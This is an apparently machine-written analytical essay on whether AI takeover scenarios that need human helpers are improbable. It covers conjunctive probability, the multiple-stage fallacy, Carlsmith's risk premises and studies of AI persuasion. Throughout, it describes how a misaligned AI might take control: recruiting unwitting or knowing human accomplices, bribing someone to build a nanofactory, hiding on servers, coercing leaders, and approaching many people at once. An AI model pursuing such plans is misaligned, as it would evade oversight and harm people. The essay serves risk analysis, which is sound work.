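# Does needing human helpers make an AI takeover improbable? The multiplied-probability objection and its replies

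## Why takeover scenarios need human helpers, and the objection to them

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. The people who study this possibility mostly have in mind a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) that is capable enough to carry out a plan over weeks or years. In many of their scenarios, the plan at some point requires a physical task, and the AI, which has no body, gets a person to do it.

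Critics object that a takeover plan relying on many human helpers can fail at many points, because people refuse requests, make mistakes, gossip and call the police. Defenders of the scenarios answer that a capable AI would not need to depend on any one person agreeing, since it could ask someone else. Nobody can estimate how likely such a plan is to succeed without some idea of how many people it involves and what they understand about it, and the published scenarios differ widely on both.

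### Why software would need hands

A program in a data centre can write, calculate, trade, send messages and break into other computers, but it cannot carry a box across a room. Robots narrow that gap, and in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon robots will close it. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, suspects that humanoid robots lack good control software more than good bodies. Lee, a journalist who has written a lot about self-driving cars and delivery robots, has more doubts about the bodies. He thinks current machines cannot match the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the force that a fragile object will bear. A human body also works for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wore out after a week would be no use to any business.

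Cotra and Lee ask when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing, including by operating mines and chip factories, if every human died. This is a more demanding milestone than a takeover. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median guess of fifty. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people.

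Almost none of the millions of people in that last figure would be helpers in a takeover plan. They already do the work for ordinary wages, and an engineer at a power station would keep it running whatever the AI intended. The AI's dependence on them would become a problem after the takeover, chiefly if its plan killed everyone, which is why Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for extinction. An AI that took control and left people alive could keep them at their jobs.

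The objection concerns the number of roles, *k*, rather than the size of the workforce that keeps AI running. A *role* is a task in the plan that some human must carry out, and an *approach* is one request to one person to fill a role. Cotra does link the two numbers, because if automation shrinks that workforce to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be all the human help a takeover requires. Lee doubts that the workforce will get that small while robots still leave the last 1% of many jobs to people, because those jobs are scattered, and an AI that needs something from a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine.

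Software can already pay strangers for errands. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (2026), a website called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 and now connects hundreds of thousands of people with AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes small jobs, such as collecting a registered package from a post office or holding up a sign in public for $100. The Decoder thinks the platform is probably a gimmick, and that may be right, but it shows that no technical barrier prevents AI agents from hiring people. It is much weaker evidence that people would take on more consequential tasks, since someone willing to fetch a parcel for a stranger may not be willing to do more.

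### One errand, a set of allies, or a whole workforce

The scenario with the fewest human helpers is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for two decades that AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. In the essay's example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, gets access to the internet and orders proteins from one of the many firms that make them on request. It then bribes or persuades "some human who has no idea they're dealing with an AGI" to mix them. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds more machines that kill the whole human population at once.

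Here k is one, or two if the firm's staff count, though agreeing is ordinary business for them. The person with the beaker is an *unwitting helper*, someone who does a task without knowing what it serves or that an AI is behind it. Yudkowsky calls the story a lower bound because a powerful enough intelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. The same essay mentions a route with no human in it, in which an AI breaks into enough computers to build a successor smarter than itself. For Yudkowsky, then, the human errand is just a convenient example, and a critic who showed that it would probably go wrong would leave his argument about as strong as before.

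Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a scenario that involves far more people, partly because each AI in it is much less capable. He sets superintelligence aside and supposes only that AIs match skilled humans, with their strength coming from their numbers. If training the first such system takes 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations and running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, the computing power that trained the system could run copies for a total of 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. That is about 300 million years of work, or several hundred million copies working for a year.

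The owner of a server can switch off any AI copies running on it, so Karnofsky's AIs need a base that humans will not shut down. Human allies can own or rent the property and the servers, so that the base belongs on paper to a person. Other people would be useful because of their positions, such as a political leader or a company head who cooperates under threat. Some of these people would be unwitting, while others would be *knowing accomplices*, people who help while understanding the aim. Karnofsky imagines AIs openly promising these accomplices better treatment once the AIs are in charge.

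Karnofsky gives no figure for k, the number of tasks that some human *must* carry out, and it is hard to derive one from his account. In a variant where humans have kept AI scarce, a single AI begins with "a few human allies" and grows from there. In the main version, the AIs might not need allies at all, because they might hide their activities on the servers of the company that runs them, or might already be operating military equipment. An ally who is useful but whom the AIs could do without doesn't add to k, so a reader who treats every human in Karnofsky's account as a point of failure will overestimate it.

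James Fodor, in a critique of scenarios by Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Cotra, objects that they pass over the practical work of developing and building anything new. New technology, on Fodor's account, takes more than intelligence. It takes precision manufacturing, particular raw materials, long rounds of testing, and know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. A factory for computer chips costs billions of dollars. Fodor concludes that even an AGI would need years to design and build a working nanofactory, and that a group of people hired online could not put one together from nothing in a few months, however clever the system directing them. Secrecy would make it harder still, given the equipment and human talent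 involved. (Fodor also doubts that an AI could win people's loyalty over text or video, which is a separate point about persuasion.)

If that is right, Yudkowsky's k of one is too low. The person with the beaker would need a laboratory, suppliers, and people to run years of failed experiments. But Fodor's evidence is mostly about time and money, so the headcount has to be inferred. The inference is reasonable, since projects that last a decade and cost billions employ a great many people. However, human institutions ran those projects at human speed, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI would need as much trial and error.

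MIRI's *The Problem*, arguing the other side, grants that testing would slow an AI down, so a civilisation thinking 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily invent things 10,000 times faster. But it argues that the amount of testing is partly a choice. Software developers at Google try several designs a day because each trial is quick and easy, whereas designers of space probes rely on careful planning and simulation because every real test is expensive. All physical tests would be slow for a mind that thinks very fast, so it would plan as the probe designers do. Fewer experiments would presumably require fewer people to run them. This plausibly explains how the workforce might shrink, but not by how much, and it would be hard to reduce the human help to a single errand without assuming that the AI's designs work nearly the first time.

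Lee has a thought experiment that supports Fodor on the need for skilled workers: if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge was never written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on that knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, or that the systems will be good enough at learning to recover it by experiment. If Cotra is right, AI systems could supply the expertise while people with cameras and earpieces did the physical work. A takeover would then still need the large workforce that Fodor's examples suggest, but the workers could be unskilled. Lee accepts that this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but raises an early form of the objection by doubting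 that the people would put up with it.

### What happens to k when AI replaces the people

Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Fodor suggest different numbers of human helpers partly because they imagine AIs of different ability. The number also depends on how much of the surrounding world still runs on human labour. The fullest discussion of that is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is mainly about humans who use AI to seize power, such as heads of state, military officials and AI company executives. It is useful here because seizing a country has so far depended on human labour, whoever attempts it.

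Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a working population, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Anyone staging a coup today needs soldiers to go along with it. Forethought attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The number needed can still be modest. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions that could stop the rest of the army from stepping in. A battalion has at least several hundred soldiers, so a few battalions could be as few as about a thousand people. Not all of them need to understand what they are part of, and presumably many know only their orders.

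AI labour could greatly reduce the number of human helpers a takeover needs. If an army replaces its soldiers with autonomous drones and robots, whoever controls the machines no longer needs any soldier's consent. If AI systems can do weapons research and run factories, nobody has to hire engineers and workers to do it. Forethought notes that building a private army is currently slow and visible, and involves so many people that secrecy is nearly impossible. Automation removes the people who might refuse to help or tell someone about the plan. At the extreme, Forethought describes one person carrying out a coup with no human supporters.

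Forethought's argument may not fully apply to a misaligned AI. It assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, and several of its routes also require that governments or armies have already deployed such systems. The people in its scenarios often start with advantages that an AI acting on its own would lack. A head of state can order the army to buy robots and insist, with some legal backing, that the robots obey. A misaligned AI has no such authority, but it might not need any if it is the system that the army installs. Officials would then have given it the decisive positions for ordinary reasons, such as fear of falling behind a rival, and the AI would not have had to approach anyone for help.

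Forethought briefly considers the misaligned case, in which people might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear to share their aims, succeed for a while, and then lose power to those systems. The plotters fill whatever human roles the takeover has. They fall somewhere between unwitting helpers and knowing accomplices, because they know that AI is involved and that they are overthrowing a government, and are mistaken only about who will end up in charge. A courier hired through RentAHuman is another in-between case, knowing that the client is an AI but perhaps not what the parcel is for.

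Any estimate of k therefore applies only to a particular time. The number falls as machines take over the work of armies and laboratories, so an estimate that suits today's world would be too high for the automated future Forethought describes. Sceptics and defenders may disagree partly because they are picturing different decades.

### The objection and the reply

A *conjunctive chain* is a plan that succeeds only if every step succeeds. If someone has to take a bus to catch the last ferry, missing the bus ruins the trip even if the ferry runs on time. A *disjunctive plan* succeeds if any one of several routes or attempts succeeds. Someone locked out of the house can get in if they find an open window or reach the neighbour who keeps a spare key.

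*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the rule for each. When an outcome requires several conditions together, its probability can be no higher than that of the least likely condition. When any one condition is enough, the probability can be no lower than that of the most likely one. In symbols, for two conditions A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

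P(A or B) ≥ max(P(A), P(B))

These limits hold whether or not the conditions influence each other. The explainer's examples come from the debate about AI risk. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats an AI catastrophe as requiring all of six conditions, while Nate Soares of MIRI treats it as something any of several conditions could cause. According to the explainer, real cases usually mix the two forms, as when a disaster follows if A and B both hold, or if C holds alone.

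The objection treats human help as a conjunctive chain. It depends on *exposure*, which is the discovery of the plan by people able to act against it. In premises, it runs:

1. The plan has k roles, and it fails if any of them stays empty.
2. Each approach may fail, because the person refuses or does the job badly.
3. Each approach may expose the plan.
4. Exposure ends the plan.

**Conclusion:** the more roles a plan has, the less likely it is to succeed.

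The reply is just as short:

1. When an approach fails, the AI can make another one to somebody else.
2. It can also make many approaches at the same time.

**Conclusion:** a role stays empty only if every approach for it fails, which may be unlikely even when each single approach probably fails.

MIRI gives a broader version, in which a superintelligence attempts many ways of taking over at once and needs only one to work. This version is about whole plans, while the numbered reply is about people within one plan, so they need different support. The numbered reply holds only if there are enough suitable people to ask. MIRI's version requires several complete plans, each with its own roles, and the failure of one must not expose the others.

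The objection and the numbered reply can both be correct about structure. A plan with human helpers is conjunctive across roles, because every role must be filled, and disjunctive within each role, because any suitable person can fill it. Pointing out that a scenario has many steps, or that an AI has many options, therefore settles very little without numbers.

The premises differ a good deal in strength. Premise 1 is true almost by definition once k counts only indispensable tasks, so the dispute is over how large k is. Premise 2 is hard to deny, and the conclusion needs little more than that. If each added role has some chance of going wrong even when all the others go right, adding roles lowers the plan's odds of success. The conclusion doesn't establish how quickly they fall. Fifty roles that almost anyone would fill might lower the odds less than a single role that almost nobody would.

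Premise 3 depends heavily on what the helper knows, because only a knowing accomplice can reveal the aim. An unwitting helper can still report that something about the job seemed odd. Premise 4 is the boldest of the four, and surely too strong as written, because people sometimes receive warnings and do nothing. A careful sceptic would claim only that exposure usually ends the plan, or ends it often enough to matter.

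The reply answers premise 2 but not premise 3, and it may even make the problem in premise 3 worse. Anyone the AI asks could expose the plan, including those who say no, so an AI that fills a role by asking twenty people has also given twenty people a chance to raise the alarm. Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether asking more people helps the AI fill roles more than it raises the risk of exposure.

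## Listing the steps and multiplying their probabilities

A sceptic who doubts that a takeover plan needing many human helpers would succeed lists the people who must cooperate, estimates the probability that each will, and multiplies the estimates. The method is sound in principle, but careless use can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen.

### Six roles, one approach each

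The *chain rule* gives the probability that several events all happen. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

"P(B given A)" means the probability of B if A has happened, which may be very different from the probability of B in general. Suppose the chance of snow tonight is 20%, the chance that trains run late after snow is 50%, and the chance that a commuter on a late train misses a meeting is 80%. The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8%. The calculation uses 50% for late trains, even if trains run late on only 5% of ordinary mornings, because it applies to a morning after snow.

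In the sceptic's simplest case, a plan has six roles and the AI makes one approach for each. The acceptance rate, *a*, is the probability that one approach yields a person who does the task, and here it is 70%. Any refusal or botched job ends the plan. If 70% is the right figure for each role given that people have already filled the earlier ones, then:

P(all six roles filled) = 0.7<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.12

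So each helper will probably come through, but the plan has only about a 12% chance of getting all six. Its chance of success is at most about 12%, because the AI could fill every role and still fail for some other reason, such as exposure. The overall chance of takeover could be higher, since there may be other plans.

The same calculation with other numbers gives:

| Probability for each role | 3 roles | 6 roles | 12 roles | 50 roles |
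|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 1.6% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 1.4% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% | 61% |

A plan that needs fifty helpers, each 99% likely to agree, has better odds than one that needs six, each 90% likely to agree. The result is sensitive to small changes in these probabilities. With six roles, an acceptance rate of 60% gives the plan about a 5% chance, and a rate of 80% gives it about 26%. With twelve roles, the chances are 0.2% and 7%. Two people who differ modestly about how helpful strangers are can therefore give estimates for the whole plan that differ by a factor of thirty, even if they agree on everything else.

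### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed "six stages of doom" that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By early January 2016 Silver had raised his estimate only to 12 or 13%, according to Fortune (2016). Trump won the nomination.

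Yudkowsky used this forecast as his main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, written during the primaries. He defines the *multiple-stage fallacy* as making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and multiplying middling probabilities. He argues that people who do this usually make three errors.

The first error Yudkowsky describes is failing to condition on earlier successes. A forecaster who considers stage five has to imagine a world in which stages one to four went well, which may be very different from the world the forecaster expects. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver thought about the later primaries, he pictured Trump as he looked in August instead of a Trump who had been winning up to March. Knowing the rule doesn't fully prevent the error, because people seem to change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through it.

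Forecasters also ignore alternative routes. If there are two ways to reach a stage, or a way around it, the outcome doesn't need everything on the list. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mistake mattered much in Silver's forecast, though he says he has often seen it elsewhere.

The remaining error is the habit of giving every stage a middling probability. People are reluctant to write 97%, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence, and multiplying enough middling figures always gives a product close to zero. A sceptic who wants a low answer therefore has a reason to add stages. In the example with six helpers, someone who never goes above 95% for a single role can't get above 74% for the plan, however easy the roles are.

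Trump's victory is weak evidence for this diagnosis, because events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky grants that a low figure in 2015 might not have been crazy. His better evidence comes from later in the race, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, which were collecting the remaining delegates and winning at the convention. Prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put the chance at 74%. To reach that figure, a forecaster would have had to give one stage about 90% and the other about 80%, which would have seemed reckless without the market's estimate as support.

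Even this comparison is a little unfair to Silver. The market knew how Trump had got through the first four stages, by what margins and against which rivals, while a forecast made in August had to cover every way he might get through. But the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016), which calls the six-stage theory a wrong path, supports the point about conditioning. By its account, Trump had lasted long enough by January for the party's nomination rules to favour him, which made the later stages easier, and by early February his nomination was near-inevitable.

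Silver explained his mistake differently. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* reports that he admitted to "a big mistake" and to overconfidence. He mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model, which had left him relying on educated guesses. None of the five lessons the article lists is about dividing the race into stages. Perhaps the guesses were bad and multiplying them only carried their errors into the result.

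### The case for multiplying anyway

The word "fallacy" can suggest that breaking an event into steps is itself the mistake, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained about this ambiguity. The chain rule is a theorem, so the fallacy can only be making the three errors while using steps. Anyone who accuses an estimate of the fallacy has to show where the estimate goes wrong.

Yudkowsky had called one of Jeff Kaufman's blog posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) replied to each charge. Kaufman said that his probabilities had been conditional all along, as a footnote in the original post explained. He had considered other routes to revival and thought them so unlikely that leaving them out barely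 mattered. He also said he had not been looking for reasons to doubt, since he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had exceeded a threshold he had set in advance.

He conceded two points. His first version had so many "other" categories that unspecified problems alone had a 75% chance of ruining the plan, which he corrected in a later model. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine several surprising successes and then reason as though one had seen them happen.

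Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post worked through that difficulty for cryonics. Kaufman's figures give someone only about a 3% chance of being frozen properly and staying frozen. If that does happen, there is probably a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. In that case, revival research would probably be further along too, and most of the later obstacles would be smaller. Kaufman's list had around thirty steps, and conditioning each one on all the steps before it is daunting even for someone who knows to do it.

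Kaufman supports the method with an example from business. A conversion funnel is the series of steps that turns a stranger into a customer, such as seeing an advertisement, visiting a website and buying something. People estimate the rate at each step and multiply the rates together. Kaufman says this gives decent results, much better than guessing the overall rate. The method works well in business partly because companies can count how many people complete each step, whereas nobody could count how often candidates like Trump survive an Iowa caucus.

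For a plan that relies on human helpers, researchers can count how often people agree to a stranger's request and then do what they agreed to do, but not how often an AI gains control of the world after filling six roles. The sceptic's multiplication is therefore better supported for the first part of the plan than for the whole plan.

Good forecasters apparently multiply probabilities too. A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, who recalled the method Yudkowsky was criticising as one that the top forecasters "would use all the time". The project was part of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) treats the project's data as important evidence about how to predict accurately. But the recollection is just testimony, and people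 who forecast well might do so for other reasons. Multiplying may also suit geopolitics in particular. If people tend to overrate the chance that a border incident leads to war, making them spell out each step in between would correct a real bias. The same exercise would make predictions worse in a field where people already expect too little to happen.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known use of the method on AI risk is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He estimated the probability that by 2070 misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He split the question into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.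 Their median answers in May 2023 appear in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 90% |
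| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some AI in use does seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | about 5% | about 0.2% |

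Carlsmith was very unsure of his 5% estimate. When he used low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. He also discussed the multiple-stage fallacy, agreeing that people may fail to update on earlier premises and may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. But he pointed out that using few premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, risks "hiding conjunctiveness". Someone who estimates a claim in a single step may not notice that it depends on several others all being true.

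That seems right, and it applies to takeover stories. "The AI gets some people to help" is one short clause, so a reader may give it a generous probability without asking how many people are needed or what each of them has to do.

To check his estimate, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%. The match is less reassuring than it could be because, as he acknowledges, he was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his figures consistent.

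The superforecasters provide a slightly more independent check, and their results are less favourable to the method. Their overall probability for all six premises was 1%, about five times the product of their median answers for each premise. Yudkowsky would predict a gap in that direction. The gap could also be partly an artefact, because the median for each premise may come from a different person, so the product of the medians need not match anyone's view. A proper test for the fallacy would compare each forecaster's direct estimate with the product of that forecaster's own answers.

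### How much each error matters

How much ignoring alternative routes matters depends on the list. Carlsmith accepted that his product was a lower bound, and thought catastrophes outside his six premises would add a percentage point or two. If his premises cover most of the ways power-seeking AI could end in disaster, this objection can't change his answer much.

It can move the sceptic's 12% a long way, because a calculation with one approach per role simply leaves out the defenders' reply.

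Poor conditioning is harder to spot because the written estimates don't show it. One person's estimates for different steps tend to come from the same general outlook. Someone who thinks that people are wary of strangers will give all six roles low figures for that one reason. If the first three people agree and do the work, the outlook was probably wrong, or this AI is unusually persuasive, so the other three roles should look easier to fill too. A sceptic who writes 70% six times has usually not adjusted the later figures for the earlier successes, which can make the product much too low.

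Disagreement makes this worse. People usually estimate the probability of an AI takeover because somebody else thinks it is much higher or lower. Each stage that turns out as the other side predicted is some evidence that the other side understands the situation better, even if the estimator can't see why. To condition properly, a sceptic would have to start trusting reasoning they find unconvincing, and few people can do that when the stages are only hypothetical.

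It isn't clear how often people assign middling probabilities to each step. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw no particular evidence that it happens often, and worried much more about people who are overconfident because their models are too simple. A reply pointed out that the two complaints are compatible. Middling probabilities for each step can multiply into a very confident conclusion, as when six steps at 50% each gave Trump a 2% chance.

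### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

A recent exchange shows how hard it is to convict anyone of the fallacy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. The review listed five places where the disaster might stop:

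1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
2. Ordinary training turns out to be enough to make them safe (70%).
3. If it isn't, better alignment methods work (70%).
4. If those fail too, a warning shot (a failed or limited AI attack that alerts people to the danger) leads humanity to shut the technology down (60%).
5. If that doesn't happen either, the AI still proves unable to defeat humanity (20%).

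The disaster has to get past all five, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, since he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they forget that every step in a long argument must be right.

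Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the reviewer had still made all three of Yudkowsky's errors. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that the review avoided the most obvious mistakes, but he thought that saying a probability is "given the earlier stages" doesn't mean those stages have actually been taken into account. He particularly disliked a remark in the review about taking "the outside view" on each step, which roughly means estimating from general experience and setting the details aside. Harms pointed out that someone could divide the next century into years and decide that a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence sounds reasonable for each. That comes to a 63% chance that everyone dies. Using the same 99% for each decade instead would bring the risk down to about 10%, so the result depends more on how the century is divided than on AI.

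Harms lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out, including people misusing an obedient AI. But Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate and larger probability of 8%, so that complaint is about which question to ask. Harms's charge of poor conditioning is stronger. The review gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working and, if it fails, gives better methods a 70% chance too. The failure of ordinary training would suggest that the whole problem is harder, so one would expect the second figure to be somewhat lower. Lowering it to 50% would raise the total from 2.6% to 4.3%, a real difference but far too small to bring Bentham's Bulldog round to the book's conclusion.

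Harms also multiplies when it suits the argument. To dispute the 60% for warning shots, Harms lists five things that must all happen: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to band together, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms then quotes Bentham's Bulldog's own remark that five steps at 80% come to about one in three. This is a fair use of the method, because "we'd shut it down" leaves these conditions unstated. But it is open to the same objection. People who had just fought an AI and won would surely be more willing to ban it than people are now, so 80% may be too low for the last step.

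Harms would prefer two stages: humanity might never build superintelligence, and if it does, things might turn out fine. That removes most of the opportunities to multiply middling figures. It also makes the disagreement clearer, since the last four figures from Bentham's Bulldog together imply a risk of just under 3% once such AI exists, while Harms considers anything below 5% overconfident or uninformed. But two stages explain very little about why they differ, and the longer list gave Harms something specific to dispute.

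### Checking a list of steps

Three questions catch most of what can go wrong:

1. Is each step necessary, or could the plan succeed without it?
2. Does each probability assume that all the earlier steps succeeded?
3. Does the answer change when someone splits a step in two or merges two into one?

The sceptic's six roles do badly on the first question because, even if all six are necessary, the first person asked doesn't have to be the one who fills each role. On the second question, the calculation is correct only if 70% is still the right figure for the sixth role after five people have filled theirs, and the sceptic would have to argue for that.

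Suppose that filling a role means agreeing to the task, turning up, and doing it correctly. If a cautious estimator gives each of these parts 70%, the probability of filling the role falls from 70% to 34%, and the probability of filling all six roles falls from 12% to about 0.2%, although nobody has learned anything new about the plan. The three parts would need to average about 89% each to be consistent with the original 70%.

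A mismatch like this means that one of the estimates is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The probabilities for the smaller parts may be too low, as Yudkowsky would suspect. Or the original 70% may be too high because the estimator considered whether people would agree and forgot that they also had to turn up, the kind of oversight Carlsmith had in mind.

The same check applies to Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking AI goes on to disempower nearly everyone. He gives it a probability of 40%, and a plan with six human roles would be one way for it to come true. A reader who accepts both the 40% and the sceptic's 12% has to explain the difference, which could come from plans that need no helpers or from second and third attempts to fill a role. Otherwise at least one of the two figures has to change. The acceptance rate behind the 12% is easier to test than the 40%, because researchers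 can count how often people say yes.

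## Estimating how often people asked to help say yes

The acceptance rate, *a*, has two parts, because someone who agrees to a task may still forget it, cheat or make a mess of it:

a = P(agrees) × P(does the task properly, given agreement)

If half the people asked agree, and 70% of those deliver, *a* is 35%.

To measure *a* directly, researchers would need an AI to ask a random sample of people to fill roles like those in a takeover plan. Nobody seems to have done this, and an ethics board probably wouldn't allow it. Researchers have instead counted how often people change an opinion, sign a petition, click a link, install an app or apply for an odd job.

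How well these counts apply to a takeover depends on what the helpers know. Some helpers are unwitting, some are knowing accomplices, and some fall in between because they are paid and don't ask questions even if a task seems strange. There is a good deal of evidence about people unwittingly doing trivial things, but almost none about people knowingly helping an AI do something terrible.

### Opinions, petitions and donations

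The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The leading models moved opinion roughly 9 to 12 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For one of them, GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

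A ten-point shift in opinion is different from a 10% acceptance rate. It could mean that everybody moved ten points, from disagreeing to disagreeing a bit less, and that nobody would behave differently. It could also mean that a few people changed their minds completely. Either way, the participants only rated their opinion on a scale, and nobody asked them to spend time helping.

Later experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), did include a request. AI models talked to people for about seven minutes about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. Willing participants could then sign on the petition's website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who finished signing. In the first of two experiments, people who had talked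 to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total.

These figures are closer to an acceptance rate, but they measure the difference that persuasion made:

effect = P(signs after persuasion) − P(signs after a neutral chat)

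The acceptance rate for a petition is higher than the effect of persuasion because it includes people who would have signed anyway. For a role in a takeover plan, the two would be nearly equal, since hardly anyone would do the task unprompted. But it isn't clear that persuasion would still add nearly twenty percentage points. A good conversation might multiply people's existing willingness, in which case it would achieve very little when they start with almost none. Petitions can't settle this, since signing one is easy and many people do it.

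In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gather the most signatures, and the correlation between the two was indistinguishable from zero. The large opinion studies are therefore a poor guide to *a*, even for ranking one AI against another. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the changes of opinion came mainly from people who didn't. If that holds more generally, AI is better at getting sympathisers to act than opponents. A plan that depends on knowing accomplices would then be limited by how many people already like its aim.

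All these participants were paid to talk to an AI. Outside a paid survey, many people would never reply to the first message, and the researchers doubt that such engagement would be easy to get at scale. They also say the acts they measured required relatively little of participants.

In a third set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Across 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Among people who began by opposing the position in question, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, against 24–34% after talking to a human. The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of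 human length at human speed.

In the last of these experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI raised them by about 21 pence. But filling a role depends on whether someone acts at all, so the share of people who gave anything is more relevant than the average amount. The AI led by 6 percentage points on that measure.

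Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This decline matters a lot if a helper has to stay committed for a year, but hardly at all if the helper does one errand the same day.

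An AI capable of taking over would probably be more persuasive than any of these models, as a defender can object, but in the data persuasiveness rises only gradually with computing power. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points of opinion change, and a hundred times as much about 3.2. Training a model specifically to persuade could add more. These estimates come from chatbots, and it would be rash to extend them to a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky describes. The debaters' defeat does show that text can be more persuasive than what the best human persuaders write.

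### Clicks, apps and a supposed prank

Unwitting helpers are mistaken about what they are doing, so experiments on deception come closer to their situation. Most of these experiments study phishing, in which a fraudulent message tries to get people to click a link or hand over information. Researchers send harmless imitations and count how many people click.

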